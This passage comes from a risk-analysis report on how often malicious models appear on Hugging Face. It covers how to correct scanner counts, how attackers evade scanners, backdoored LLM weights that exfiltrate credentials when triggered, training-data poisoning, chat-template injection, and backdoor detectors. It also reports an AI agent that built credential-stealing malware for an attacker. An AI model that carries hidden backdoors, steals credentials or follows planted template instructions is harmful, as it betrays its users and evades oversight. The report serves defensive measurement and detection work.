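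*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 repositories that contain GGUF files, which is a fairer denominator. With it, the five malicious models amount to 22 per million repositories, about 14 times the headline rate.

Hodgkinson scanned only about the first 20 megabytes of each file to avoid downloading enormous files. This was enough to check the template but not to find a program at the end. If he had run the scan on 25 November, he would have passed both Mir2k models, because their templates were still clean and the trojan was beyond the part he read.

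Hodgkinson found no malicious templates, but Canary's developer later found 24, although the hub had gained only about 28,000 GGUF models between the two counts. If all 24 were among the new models, more than 800 per million of those would have been malicious, which seems unlikely. The counts probably differ because Hodgkinson grouped similar templates and inspected about 50, while Canary applies fixed rules to more than 130,000.

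Public scans don't cover private repositories. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, April 2026) describes an attacker who stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. This case doesn't belong in a count of malicious models because the attacker didn't publish one, but it shows that outside observers can miss malicious activity on the hub.

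### Test uploads

Researchers upload dangerous-looking models to test scanners, and a count that isn't filtered by intent will include them. Hugging Face points users to a demonstration repository that sets off JFrog's scanner. Protect AI's bounty programme, which pays people for finding new ways to attack through model files, had received more than 200 reports by April 2025. One participant's upload, *modelaudit GGUF chat-template SSTI scanner evasion*, contains a working malicious template designed to get past Protect AI's checks. Only the programme's staff and scanner can access it. Other tests are open to anyone, such as *GGUF tensor-offset out-of-bounds PoC*, a malformed 160-byte file that makes one loading tool fail. Its page showed 65 downloads in a month.

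A repository's name helps only a little in telling tests from attacks. The example that Canary's developer calls the clearest is a template that inserts a link into the conversation and tells the model not to mention it. It came from a repository with "test" in its name and may well have been an experiment, but attackers also test their work, and they can call a finished attack a test.

These differences explain much of the gap between Protect AI and Düzgün. If JFrog's 96% applied to all 51,700 of Protect AI's flagged models, about 2,070 would remain, which reduces the gap by a factor of 25. This is a rough guide, because JFrog derived the 96% only from pickle files marked "unsafe". Using GGUF repositories as Düzgün's denominator reduces the gap by another factor of 14, leaving a factor of about 66. Test uploads, attacks in file types that Düzgün did not search and removals between the two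 dates could all contribute, but the published totals are too coarse to show how much. The rate in *Models Are Codes*, 129 per million, falls in between, as one might expect from a search for hostile code in a wider range of files.

### Prevalence and upload rate

On 24 November 2026, two days before Düzgün's search, JFrog published a post titled *The Agent That Robbed Itself* about a campaign that began and ended that day. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the unidentified attacker was directing an AI agent on ARTEX, an open-source platform. Criminals use ARTEX to automate break-ins, according to an FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

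The agent published a fake Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing credentials. The program ran when a user allowed the loading library to execute the repository's Python code, and the agent also hid it in two pickle files. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the program posted the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. The account then created nine malformed repositories to test how a loading tool behaved. Five hours after the first attempt, it published another fake model, without weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning.

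Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Two of the 13 were models intended for victims, nine were tests, and the names of the other two suggest they were for collecting stolen data. Even a thorough search on 26 November would not find any of them.

A search on a single day measures prevalence at that moment, and an analyst who wants to know how active attackers are needs the number of uploads per year. If uploads arrive at a steady rate, the two are related by:

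malicious models online ≈ malicious uploads per year × average time online in years

The prevalence is the number of malicious models online divided by the total number of models on the hub. The five GGUF models stayed online for between four days and a week. If five malicious models are usually online at once and they typically stay online for a week, attackers upload about 260 a year. If they typically stay online for a year, attackers upload only five a year.

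Suppose instead that attackers repeated the AI agent's campaign every day, and that Hugging Face removed each batch after 12 hours on average. The attackers would upload 4,745 repositories in a year, but only six or seven would be online at a typical moment. A researcher who searched the hub once would find about as many as Düzgün did.

In practice, uploads are uneven. All five of Düzgün's models appeared within four days, so a search on 20 November or 29 November would have found none of them. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a larger burst, also reported by JFrog. Attackers created at least 3,501 Spaces (small web applications hosted on Hugging Face) and at least 201 model repositories. They worked in waves and expected each to last no more than a couple of days. Some of the model repositories were empty and others held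 fake pages, so they are not malicious models in the sense used here. Counting them would give a total about 40 times as large as Düzgün's.

How long malicious content stays online is hard to estimate from a single search. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages among the hub's Spaces on 16 October, 23 of them published more than a year earlier. A search on one day mostly finds the pages that last, so this result doesn't show that most phishing pages survive that long. If attackers created equal numbers of pages that lasted a day and pages that lasted a year, a search would find about 365 long-lived pages for every short-lived one.

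For the chain, a company that picks models at arbitrary times needs the prevalence of malicious models among those it would choose, since it can't download a repository that the hub has already disabled. A company whose software automatically fetches new models is more exposed to short-lived malicious uploads and should pay more attention to the rate of such uploads. When a hub removes a model, any existing copies remain on users' machines and on other hubs.

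### What a usable dataset would record

An analyst could estimate both quantities from a list of individual cases with the right details. The table below shows how much of that information is available for the three campaigns of November 2026.

| | Mir2k | timdedid | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded | 22 and 24 November | 21 and 22 November | 24 November |
| Dangerous from | 26 November | Probably from upload | Upload |
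| Disabled on Hugging Face | By 28 November | By 28 November | 24 November |
| Repositories | 14, of which 12 were empty | 3, with identical files | 13, of which 2 were models for victims |
| Payload | Remote access trojan | Unknown script | Credential theft |
| Evidence of intent | Analysis of the trojan | Hidden order to run a script | Stealer's code, and the agent's leaked task list |
| Downloads | 1,946 by 27 November | 482 by 27 November | Not reported |
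| Victims | Unknown | Unknown | None known, apart from the agent |

These cases are unusually well documented, but there is almost no data on the number of victims, which is what an analyst most needs to estimate harm. Download counts are a poor substitute and change quickly. According to Faisal, total downloads of the five GGUF models rose from 2,428 on 27 November to 2,807 a day later, so a count without a date is hard to use.

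The dataset would need dates for each version of a model as well as for each repository, because Mir2k's models became dangerous days after they were uploaded. Hugging Face is in the best position to supply these dates, since it stores the versions and disables the repositories. The dataset would also need a record of each search, including its date, the file types examined and the rules for what counted as a finding. Without that record, an analyst who saw no findings for a month could not tell whether attackers had uploaded nothing or nobody had searched.

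## Correcting the counts for scanner errors

Every count of malicious models starts with a scanner, which can miss malicious models or flag harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of malicious models that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it leaves unflagged. An analyst who knows both can estimate how many of a hub's models are malicious from the share that are flagged, and can calculate the probability that a flagged model is malicious. The arithmetic is easy, but when attacks are rare it requires more precise estimates of sensitivity and specificity than published tests provide.

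### What a flag is worth

Suppose that one model in 100,000 on a hub is malicious, and that a scanner has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. If it scans 10 million models, the results on average are:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99,999 | 100,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,906 |
| All models | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 100,094 flagged models are malicious, or about one in a thousand. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the table. If p is the prevalence:

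P(malicious, given a flag) = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

The flag is still informative, since it makes the model about 95 times as likely to be malicious as before, but the starting probability is very low. If one in 1,000 of a company's downloads were malicious, a model flagged by the same scanner would have about a 9% chance of being malicious.

Scans of real models show the same pattern. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports a trial of four scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of these (1.4%) were malicious. *DITTO* (2026) looks at popular models, where attacks are presumably rarer. Of 8,859 pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result, 21 were labelled "unsafe", and the researchers found nothing malicious in any of them.

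### From the flagged share to the prevalence

A hub's flagged share mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use when a medical test makes mistakes:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Protect AI flagged about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned on Hugging Face (3.67% before rounding). If its scanner's sensitivity was 95%, the estimated prevalence depends on specificity like this:

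| Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Malicious models per million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.8% | 28,400 |
| 98% | 1.8% | 17,900 |
| 97% | 0.7% | 7,200 |
| 96.3% | About zero | About zero |

The last estimate is slightly negative because the expected number of false alarms at that specificity is a little higher than the total number of flags. So changing the assumed specificity by less than three percentage points moves the estimate from tens of thousands of malicious models per million to none. Sensitivity matters less here, since halving it would only double the first estimate.

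An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity moves the estimated prevalence by about 1,000 models per million, nearly eight times the rate that *Models Are Codes* reported. An analyst therefore has to know the specificity with an error smaller than the prevalence, which requires testing the scanner on a very large number of harmless models. A test on 3,000 is too small, because a scanner that wrongly flags one harmless model in 10,000 has a 74% chance of raising no false alarms in it, yet would produce 100 false alarms per million models on a hub.

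The practical solution is for people to read the flagged files and count only the models they confirm. If their judgments are correct, the specificity is effectively 100%, and the corrected share is the confirmed share divided by the sensitivity. The 129 per million in *Models Are Codes* would become 136 if the sensitivity was 95%, and 1,290 if it was 10%. Manual review removes the uncertainty about false alarms, but the estimate still depends on how many models the scanner misses.

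### How scanners perform in tests

For *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled a test set of 252 harmless pickle models, made with 16 software libraries, and 84 malicious ones. Other researchers have since reused it. For *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built 3,000 malicious models to get past scanners. The third set in the table below is 41 malicious models that a new tool, ModelShield, found among 105,000 Hugging Face uploads in spring 2026.

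ModelScan, PickleScan, ModelAudit and Fickling inspect a file without running it. ModelTracer and ModelShield run the model and monitor its behavior. PyTorch's restricted loader and PickleBall refuse to load any file that calls a function outside an approved list. They are not scanners, but a refusal counts as a flag.

| Tool | Flagged of 84 known malicious | Flagged of 252 harmless | Flagged of 41 newly found | Flagged of 3,000 purpose-built |
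|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 89% | 6% | 29% | 0% |
| PickleScan | 94% | 6% | 56% | 0% |
| ModelAudit | 98% | 36% | 93% | – |
| Fickling | 2% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| ModelTracer | 52% | 0% | – | 89% |
| ModelShield | 56% | 0% | – | – |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 100% | 38% | – | 68% |
| PickleBall | 100% | 20% | – | – |

A quarter of the models in Kellas and colleagues' test set are malicious, so the scanners are far more precise on it than they would be on a hub. In that set, 82% of ModelScan's flags are correct. With the same error rates and one malicious model in every 100,000, about one flag in 7,100 would be correct.

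The false alarm rates also depend on which harmless models the researchers chose. PyTorch's loader refused all 95 models from four of the 16 libraries and accepted the other 157, so its 38% is the share of the test set that came from those four libraries. Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of 1,426 popular repositories offering models only as pickle files contained a model the loader would refuse. Pradhan and colleagues measured 1.8% on 3,000 popular text-generation models, but this understates the rate because they had picked only models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed. PickleScan's rate likewise rises from 6% in the table to 29% on the larger test set in *DITTO*. An analyst correcting a hub's flagged share needs the false alarm rate for that hub's mix of models, and a company needs the rate for its own mix.

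Detection rates are also unstable. ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 malicious models, but 23 of those ran without doing anything harmful, most of them just printing a message, and one was a harmless model with the wrong label. Leaving out these 24 raises its detection rate from 56% to 78%. Whether they belong in the test depends on what counts as malicious. Fickling's detection rate was 2% in the trial behind the table, where it could not read the archive format that PyTorch uses and crashed on some other files. The test set in *DITTO* includes 83 of the same 84 malicious models, and there Fickling missed only 1.2% of the malicious files it managed to scan. A company would do well to test its scanner as installed on its own machines before relying on a published rate.

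### Scans that end without an answer

Sensitivity and specificity do not account for scanner crashes. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners at eBay on 70 malicious and 65 harmless families of artificial models. ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, but it reached one for only 67 of the 135 families and failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious ones.

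The scanner's sensitivity is 100% or 31%, depending on what a company does when a scan doesn't finish. Blocking the file stops every malicious family but also 20 harmless ones, while letting it through allows 69% of the malicious families to pass. The chain's factor for passing screening has to describe the whole procedure, including the default when the scanner fails.

Some scanners give no sign that they have failed. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their malicious test models to Hugging Face, where the general-purpose malware scanner ClamAV reported "No issue" for all of them. ClamAV was not designed to detect attacks on machine learning libraries, so a "No issue" result does not mean that a model is safe.

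### Attackers who test first

The rates on known samples are too optimistic for future attacks, partly because of where the samples come from. Scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious models in Kellas and colleagues' set before the test began, so a model that every scanner missed had almost no chance of being included. Developers also update their scanners once an attack becomes public. Pradhan and colleagues found that several older published attacks now get past few scanners, which they attribute to such updates.

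An attacker can develop new methods by testing them against the scanners. Most of the scanners in the table are free to download, and Hugging Face displays its scanners' results on a model's page. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of an attacker's attempts, and the attacker keeps making new versions until one passes. If each version's result is independent of the others, the scanner has a 12% chance of catching 20 in a row. Checking each version takes seconds. In practice the versions will resemble one another, so the attacker may need more attempts, but the scanner's sensitivity to the published version is zero because the attacker publishes only a version that has passed.

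Researchers who tried to evade scanners have done so easily. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) prepared 133 test cases and ran them on four scanners, including two that run on Hugging Face. The best scanner missed 89% and the others missed nearly all. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84 of 85 known malicious models but none of the 3,000 new ones.

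The 3,000 models are somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only three types of attack, each with 20 different payloads inserted into 1,000 models. A scanner that misses one model of a type will probably miss most of the others of that type. Averages can mislead for the same reason. PyTorch's loader stopped 68% of the models overall, but this included all 2,000 models of two types and only 39 of the 1,000 models of the third. An attacker who knew this would choose the third type, which is also the only one that doesn't need the victim to switch the loader off.

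At least one real attacker has apparently gone to this trouble. On 27 March 2026, somebody uploaded a model to Hugging Face that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. It used a technique that Liu and colleagues had published the year before. The model had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners detected it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* describes this as the first documented use of the technique outside a laboratory.

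The 41 newly found models, including this one, give a rough idea of detection between the two extremes. ModelScan caught 29% of them, compared with 89% of the known set. ModelShield chose the sample, so the sample excludes anything ModelShield missed, and the true rates could be higher or lower. The researchers describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so the others are weak evidence of how determined criminals behave.

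### Estimating what two scanners both missed

Analysts can use capture–recapture to estimate how many malicious models nobody has found. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose scanner A's confirmed findings on a hub number 60 and scanner B's number 50, with 30 models on both lists. B found 30 of A's 60, which suggests that B finds about half of all malicious models. B's 50 findings are then about half of the total, so the total is about 100. In general:

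estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / findings in common

The two scanners found 80 different models between them, so an estimated 20 escaped both.

ModelShield's results allow a rough estimate of the total number of malicious models. In the 10,000-model trial, the other scanners' flags led to eight confirmed malicious models, five of which ModelShield had also detected. If it detects the same share of malicious models generally, its 41 findings imply a total of about 66 among the 105,000 uploads. With only eight cases, though, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, which puts the total between roughly 45 and 165.

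The counts must include only confirmed findings. If A and B in the invented example also flagged 500 harmless models each, with no overlap, the formula would give a total of more than 10,000 instead of 100. Raw flags from different scanners tend to overlap little. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners on a registry of skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and reports that 82% of the flagged skills had a flag from only one scanner. *After the Party* (2026), a similar comparison, reports 24,148 listings flagged by at least one of three scanners and 446 flagged by all three. With those numbers, the formula would mostly measure how differently the scanners define a problem.

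Even if every finding is confirmed, the estimate can be far too low, because the method assumes that a model missed by A is as likely as any other to be found by B. Suppose a hub has 200 malicious models. Both scanners look for the same list of dangerous functions, and only half of the models use any of them. Each scanner catches 90% of that half and none of the rest. Each then has 90 findings, with 81 in common, and the formula gives a total of 100. Together the scanners have found 99 models, so the analyst concludes that they missed one, when they actually missed 101.

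Close agreement between the scanners makes this error worse because it looks like evidence that they have found nearly everything. For example, ModelScan and PickleScan raised the same 16 false alarms on the 252 harmless models, and both missed all 3,000 purpose-built models. At eBay, Lan and colleagues found that Fickling detected no malicious families beyond those that ModelAudit and ModelScan had detected.

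Scanners that work differently, such as one that reads files and one that runs them, are a better pair, but both still find crude attacks more easily than subtle ones. This makes the estimate too low, so an analyst should treat it as a minimum. The estimate is too high when scanners specialise. In the extreme case, where one checks only pickle files and the other only chat templates, their findings never overlap and the formula divides by zero.

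### A probability for the chain

For a company that screens pickle models with a scanner such as ModelScan, PickleScan or ModelAudit, and lets through whatever the scanner does not flag, the tests support these ranges:

| Type of attack | P(passes screening) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known methods | 2% to 11% | The 84 known malicious models |
| New uploads, method unknown | 7% to 71% | The 41 models found in spring 2026 |
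| Attacker tests against the scanner first | 89% to 100% | Liu and colleagues; Pradhan and colleagues |

The ranges reflect differences between scanners and test sets and are not confidence intervals. They apply only to files that run code. These scanners do not check for backdoored weights, which need separate detectors.

The example chain for malicious models used a 30% chance that a malicious model passes the scanner. With the chain's other values unchanged, 5% would mean one harmful incident every 667 years, and 95% would mean one every 35 years. If models from attackers who test against the scanner first pass 95% of the time, and other malicious models pass 5% of the time, then using 30% overall assumes that about 28% of malicious models come from attackers who test first.

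The company can't check that 28% against its scanner's log. Under the same assumptions, attackers who test first would account for only 2% of the malicious models that the scanner catches. An assessor who takes the mix of attackers from past detections will therefore badly underestimate the share who test first. It is safer to run the chain once for each type of attacker, state the assumed share of each, and see how much the total changes when the shares change.

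## Estimating attacks known mainly from laboratories

The scanners compared above do not check for backdoored weights, so clean scans cannot show whether a hub has no backdoored models or thousands. Most knowledge of these attacks comes from researchers who built backdoored models themselves and measured how well the backdoors worked.

### No confirmed hostile case

A web search in late 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone publishing backdoored weights on a public hub to harm users, though some sources claim that it has happened. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, says this "has already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a public hub hosted a model altered to tell lies. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, list a 2023 case in which backdoored models spread through container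 registries, which store packaged software. They take it from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Their entry names no attacker, model or victim, and it may describe a researchers' exercise.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that backdoored weights are rare. A search can miss reports, and a company that found a backdoor might tell nobody. A successful backdoor is also hard to notice because one wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake, whereas a pickle file that connects to an attacker's server creates traffic that security staff can detect. The lack of cases is somewhat better evidence against a large, crude campaign, since somebody would probably have noticed one.

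### What the experiments measure

A typical experiment estimates P(the backdoor works | an attacker tries). *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) trained AI agents to leak data through their tools when certain words appeared together, then tested each version on 1,000 queries with the trigger and 5,000 ordinary ones. The backdoor activated on more than 94% of the triggered queries and, with triggers of two or more words, on at most about 0.3% of the ordinary ones. Scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a company's normal testing would probably not reveal the backdoor.

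In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send credentials to an attacker whenever the system date was in 2026. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), this worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The agent's visible answer never mentioned sending the credentials.

This kind of success rate doesn't measure how often the trigger appears, so two backdoors with the same rate can have very different probabilities of being triggered in a year, one close to zero and the other close to one. A backdoor that needs a secret phrase stays inactive until someone types it, whereas every request in 2026 activates SilentCall's backdoor. Fogel and colleagues used phrases that users might well type anyway, such as "please answer precisely".

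Even the success rate varies with the attacker's goal and the model. When Fogel and colleagues used poisoned chat templates to make models insert an attacker's web link, the average success rate was 90% for a visible link, 81% for a hidden one and 67% for an encoded one. On AgentDojo, a standard test of whether attackers can hijack agents, the rates for three models were 69%, 61% and 19%. Larger Llama models followed the hidden instructions more reliably. After the trigger, the smallest still answered 19% of factual questions correctly and the largest 0.2%. If that pattern holds generally, rates from small laboratory models underestimate the rates for the larger models that companies prefer.

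### Poisoning somebody else's training data

To backdoor a well-known developer's own model, an outsider has to get poisoned text into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text this takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

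The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, but the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

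Souly and colleagues also tried other backdoors, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. In one experiment, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned two finished models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

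These results undermine the argument that a huge training set protects a model by dilution, but they do not amount to a complete attack. Gibberish is a nuisance and easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent stealing data, needs more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. The figure of 250 documents measures the material used, so it can't be used to estimate how many people have tried such an attack.

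### What an attack costs and how long it lasts

Souly and colleagues measured how many documents an attacker must poison, not how much money the attack would cost. Supplying that many documents seems feasible. They cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model, though a developer's filters might remove some of the text.

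Poisoning a chat template takes much less effort. The change requires fewer than ten lines and no training, and anyone with the original file can make it in under a minute using Fogel and colleagues' software. The attacker still has to persuade people to download the result, as with every kind of malicious model, and this probably takes more work than the change itself.

Some attackers don't use a model at all. The remote-control malware uploaded to Hugging Face in March 2026 posed as a Qwen2 language model, but *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that it contained no real weights, only 10.2 kilobytes of code. It still attracted downloads. An attacker who wants control of a machine has little reason to train a backdoor into a model when a fake model works.

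Evidence is mixed on whether a company can remove a backdoor from a downloaded model by fine-tuning it. Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had planted it, in a pattern they could not explain. Earlier research at Anthropic found that backdoors survived several kinds of safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites better results for targeted latent adversarial training, a specialised method that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

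Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor, as in an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). An analyst should therefore test ordinary fine-tuning on the kind of backdoor in question before counting it as reducing the risk.

### Detecting backdoored weights

The most practical detector so far is the scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches them for possible triggers. It then checks whether each candidate dominates the model's attention and makes its output unusually predictable. The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because a partial or garbled version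 often activates the backdoor too.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors (88%) in models with a fixed response to the trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six other models, which wrote insecure code when triggered. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner outperformed two earlier detectors, one of which required the hidden behaviour to be known in advance.

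Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the scanner's false alarm rate on a hub, and even 3,000 would not be enough. The backdoored models are also less varied than their number suggests. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes 12 that share one base model and one trigger and differ only in fine-tuning method and random seed.

The researchers hid the trigger from the scanner but chose the type of backdoor themselves. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other types. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to meaning instead of a fixed phrase, in this case an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt had any connection to the backdoor. This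 casts doubt on relying on memorised examples to find such triggers, but the paper did not test the full scanner, which prompts the model and tries 510 settings for generating text.

Three other detectors show how much test conditions matter. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) analyses how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) monitors a model's answers for unusual content. *LLM Forensics* (2026) looks for internal signs that a trigger is present.

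| Detector | Tested on | Detected | False alarms | Trigger known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, fixed responses | 41 backdoored and 13 clean models | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | No |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | 50 suspect models and 6 clean ones | All backdoored models | 2 of 6, or 0 of 6 after a correction | No |
| *Semantic Drift Analysis* | Answers from one backdoored model, apparently | At most 92.5% of bad answers | None | The backdoor was a published one |
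| *LLM Forensics* | Prompts to models that switch language | Nearly all triggered prompts | Nearly none | Yes |

The false alarms in the second row came from clean models that the researchers had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. They adjusted the method and retested it on the same six models, so the result of zero false alarms is optimistic, especially for a hub where uploaders train models in many different ways. In the third row, the paper reports that the detector was 92.5% accurate. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed bad answer. If half the answers were bad, the detector caught 85% of them.

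A company can still use these results to update its own estimate of the risk. If it believes a model has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor with a fixed response, and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing, the probability falls to about one in 8,000. For a backdoor triggered by meaning, the probability may hardly fall. The starting figure is the company's guess in both cases, because the researchers tested models chosen for the experiment, not a sample of a hub's uploads.

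A backdoor may be easier to detect as it activates than beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal activity, almost always detected when it was about to misbehave. *Model-as-a-Trojan* notes that monitoring an agent's tool calls can expose SilentCall. In a risk estimate, such monitoring reduces the probability or size of a loss, but not the number of backdoored models.

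### One success rate, two very different risks

Suppose a company uses 20 models from a hub, and its scanner can't detect backdoored weights. A backdoored model has a 50% chance of receiving its trigger during the year. If it does, the backdoor has a 90% chance of working, which would cost the company $10 million. For simplicity, the company's models are a random sample of the hub's 2 million. All these figures are invented. The two columns below differ only in what attackers do.

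| | Few attackers | Many attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with backdoored models online | 2 | 200 |
| Backdoored models per attacker | 1 | 20 |
| Share of the hub's models | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Harmful incidents per year | 0.000009 | 0.018 |
| Average time between incidents | 111,000 years | 56 years |
| Expected loss per year | $90 | $180,000 |

A safeguard that stopped these attacks for $90,000 a year would cost far more than the expected loss in the first column and far less than that in the second. Further laboratory work on the success rate could not show which column is right, because raising the rate from 90% to 100% would add only 11% to either expected loss, and the columns differ by a factor of 2,000.

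The difference depends on how many people want what a backdoor offers and can't get it more easily another way. There is a good case for the first column, because a thief who wants passwords can use a file that runs code, which takes less work and gets results as soon as somebody loads it. A backdoor's author has to train a model, get people to use it and wait.

On the other hand, model files that run code become less useful to attackers as companies move to safetensors and isolated test machines. AI agents also make a backdoor more valuable, because a triggered agent can send data or run commands as well as give a wrong answer. An attacker targeting one organisation may care more about staying hidden than about speed. Past detections aren't a reliable guide to which methods attackers prefer, since they overrepresent crude attacks. I would put more weight on the availability of easier alternatives,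 at least for ordinary criminals, but I can't estimate how much more from these arguments.

### Chat templates, from laboratory to use

Hidden instructions in chat templates have already been used outside demonstrations. Researchers at Pillar Security reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face decided that it was a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models. Fogel (2025) published the attack on 9 July in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, with a demonstration on one model, Phi-4-mini.

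Testing one model showed that the attack could work, but not how widely. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* describes how Fogel planned a larger study with Omer Hofman of Fujitsu. In February 2026 they and their colleagues released results for eighteen models. They also repeated the tests on three of the models with four inference engines, the programs that run a model. Success rates differed between engines by less than five percentage points on average.

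Hodgkinson found no malicious templates in a January 2026 count. The first hostile model Düzgün found went online on 21 November 2026, 500 days after Fogel's publication. Düzgün knew of no earlier report of the method being used in real attacks, and noted that one of the two campaigns followed the same pattern as the laboratory attack, though this does not show that the attackers had read the research.

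This case shows that being seen only in laboratories is a poor reason to estimate an attack's likelihood as zero. A company that chose a model in July 2025 and planned to use it for three years would have needed to allow for template attacks from the start. The case also shows that an attack that takes few resources can reach a public hub within about 16 months, even after the platforms have had a warning.

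The 500-day delay is less useful for forecasting the next attack. It ends at the first use that somebody found, and an earlier one could have started and ended between searches. Its length also depends on what counts as the same technique. Düzgün traces hiding malware inside model files to research from 2021, so the delay for that half of the Mir2k attack was about five years.

Using template attacks as the example also introduces selection bias, because attackers did adopt them. *You Are the Trigger* dates the first hidden trojan in a neural network to 2013, and 13 years later there is still no confirmed hostile case of backdoored weights in a public model. A forecaster who considers only template attacks would expect a new technique to reach real use in about 1.4 years. Including backdoored weights changes the rate to one first use in about 14 years of waiting, so a single extra case makes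 a tenfold difference. Neither figure measures how many attacks follow the first.

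## From downloads to compromised systems

The estimates so far concern how many malicious models attackers publish and how many of them pass a scanner. The number of victims also depends on who runs those models, and how. For most models the only public evidence is a download count, which an analyst can turn into an expected number of victims:

victims ≈ downloads × share made by real users × share that load the model × share whose settings let the attack run × share not stopped by other defences

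Each share applies only to the downloads that remain after the earlier shares. "Real users" includes a company's automated systems, since loading a malicious model compromises a build server just as it does a laptop. It excludes fake requests and programs that fetch files without using them. In this form, the chain suits files and scripts that run code.

### What the download counter counts

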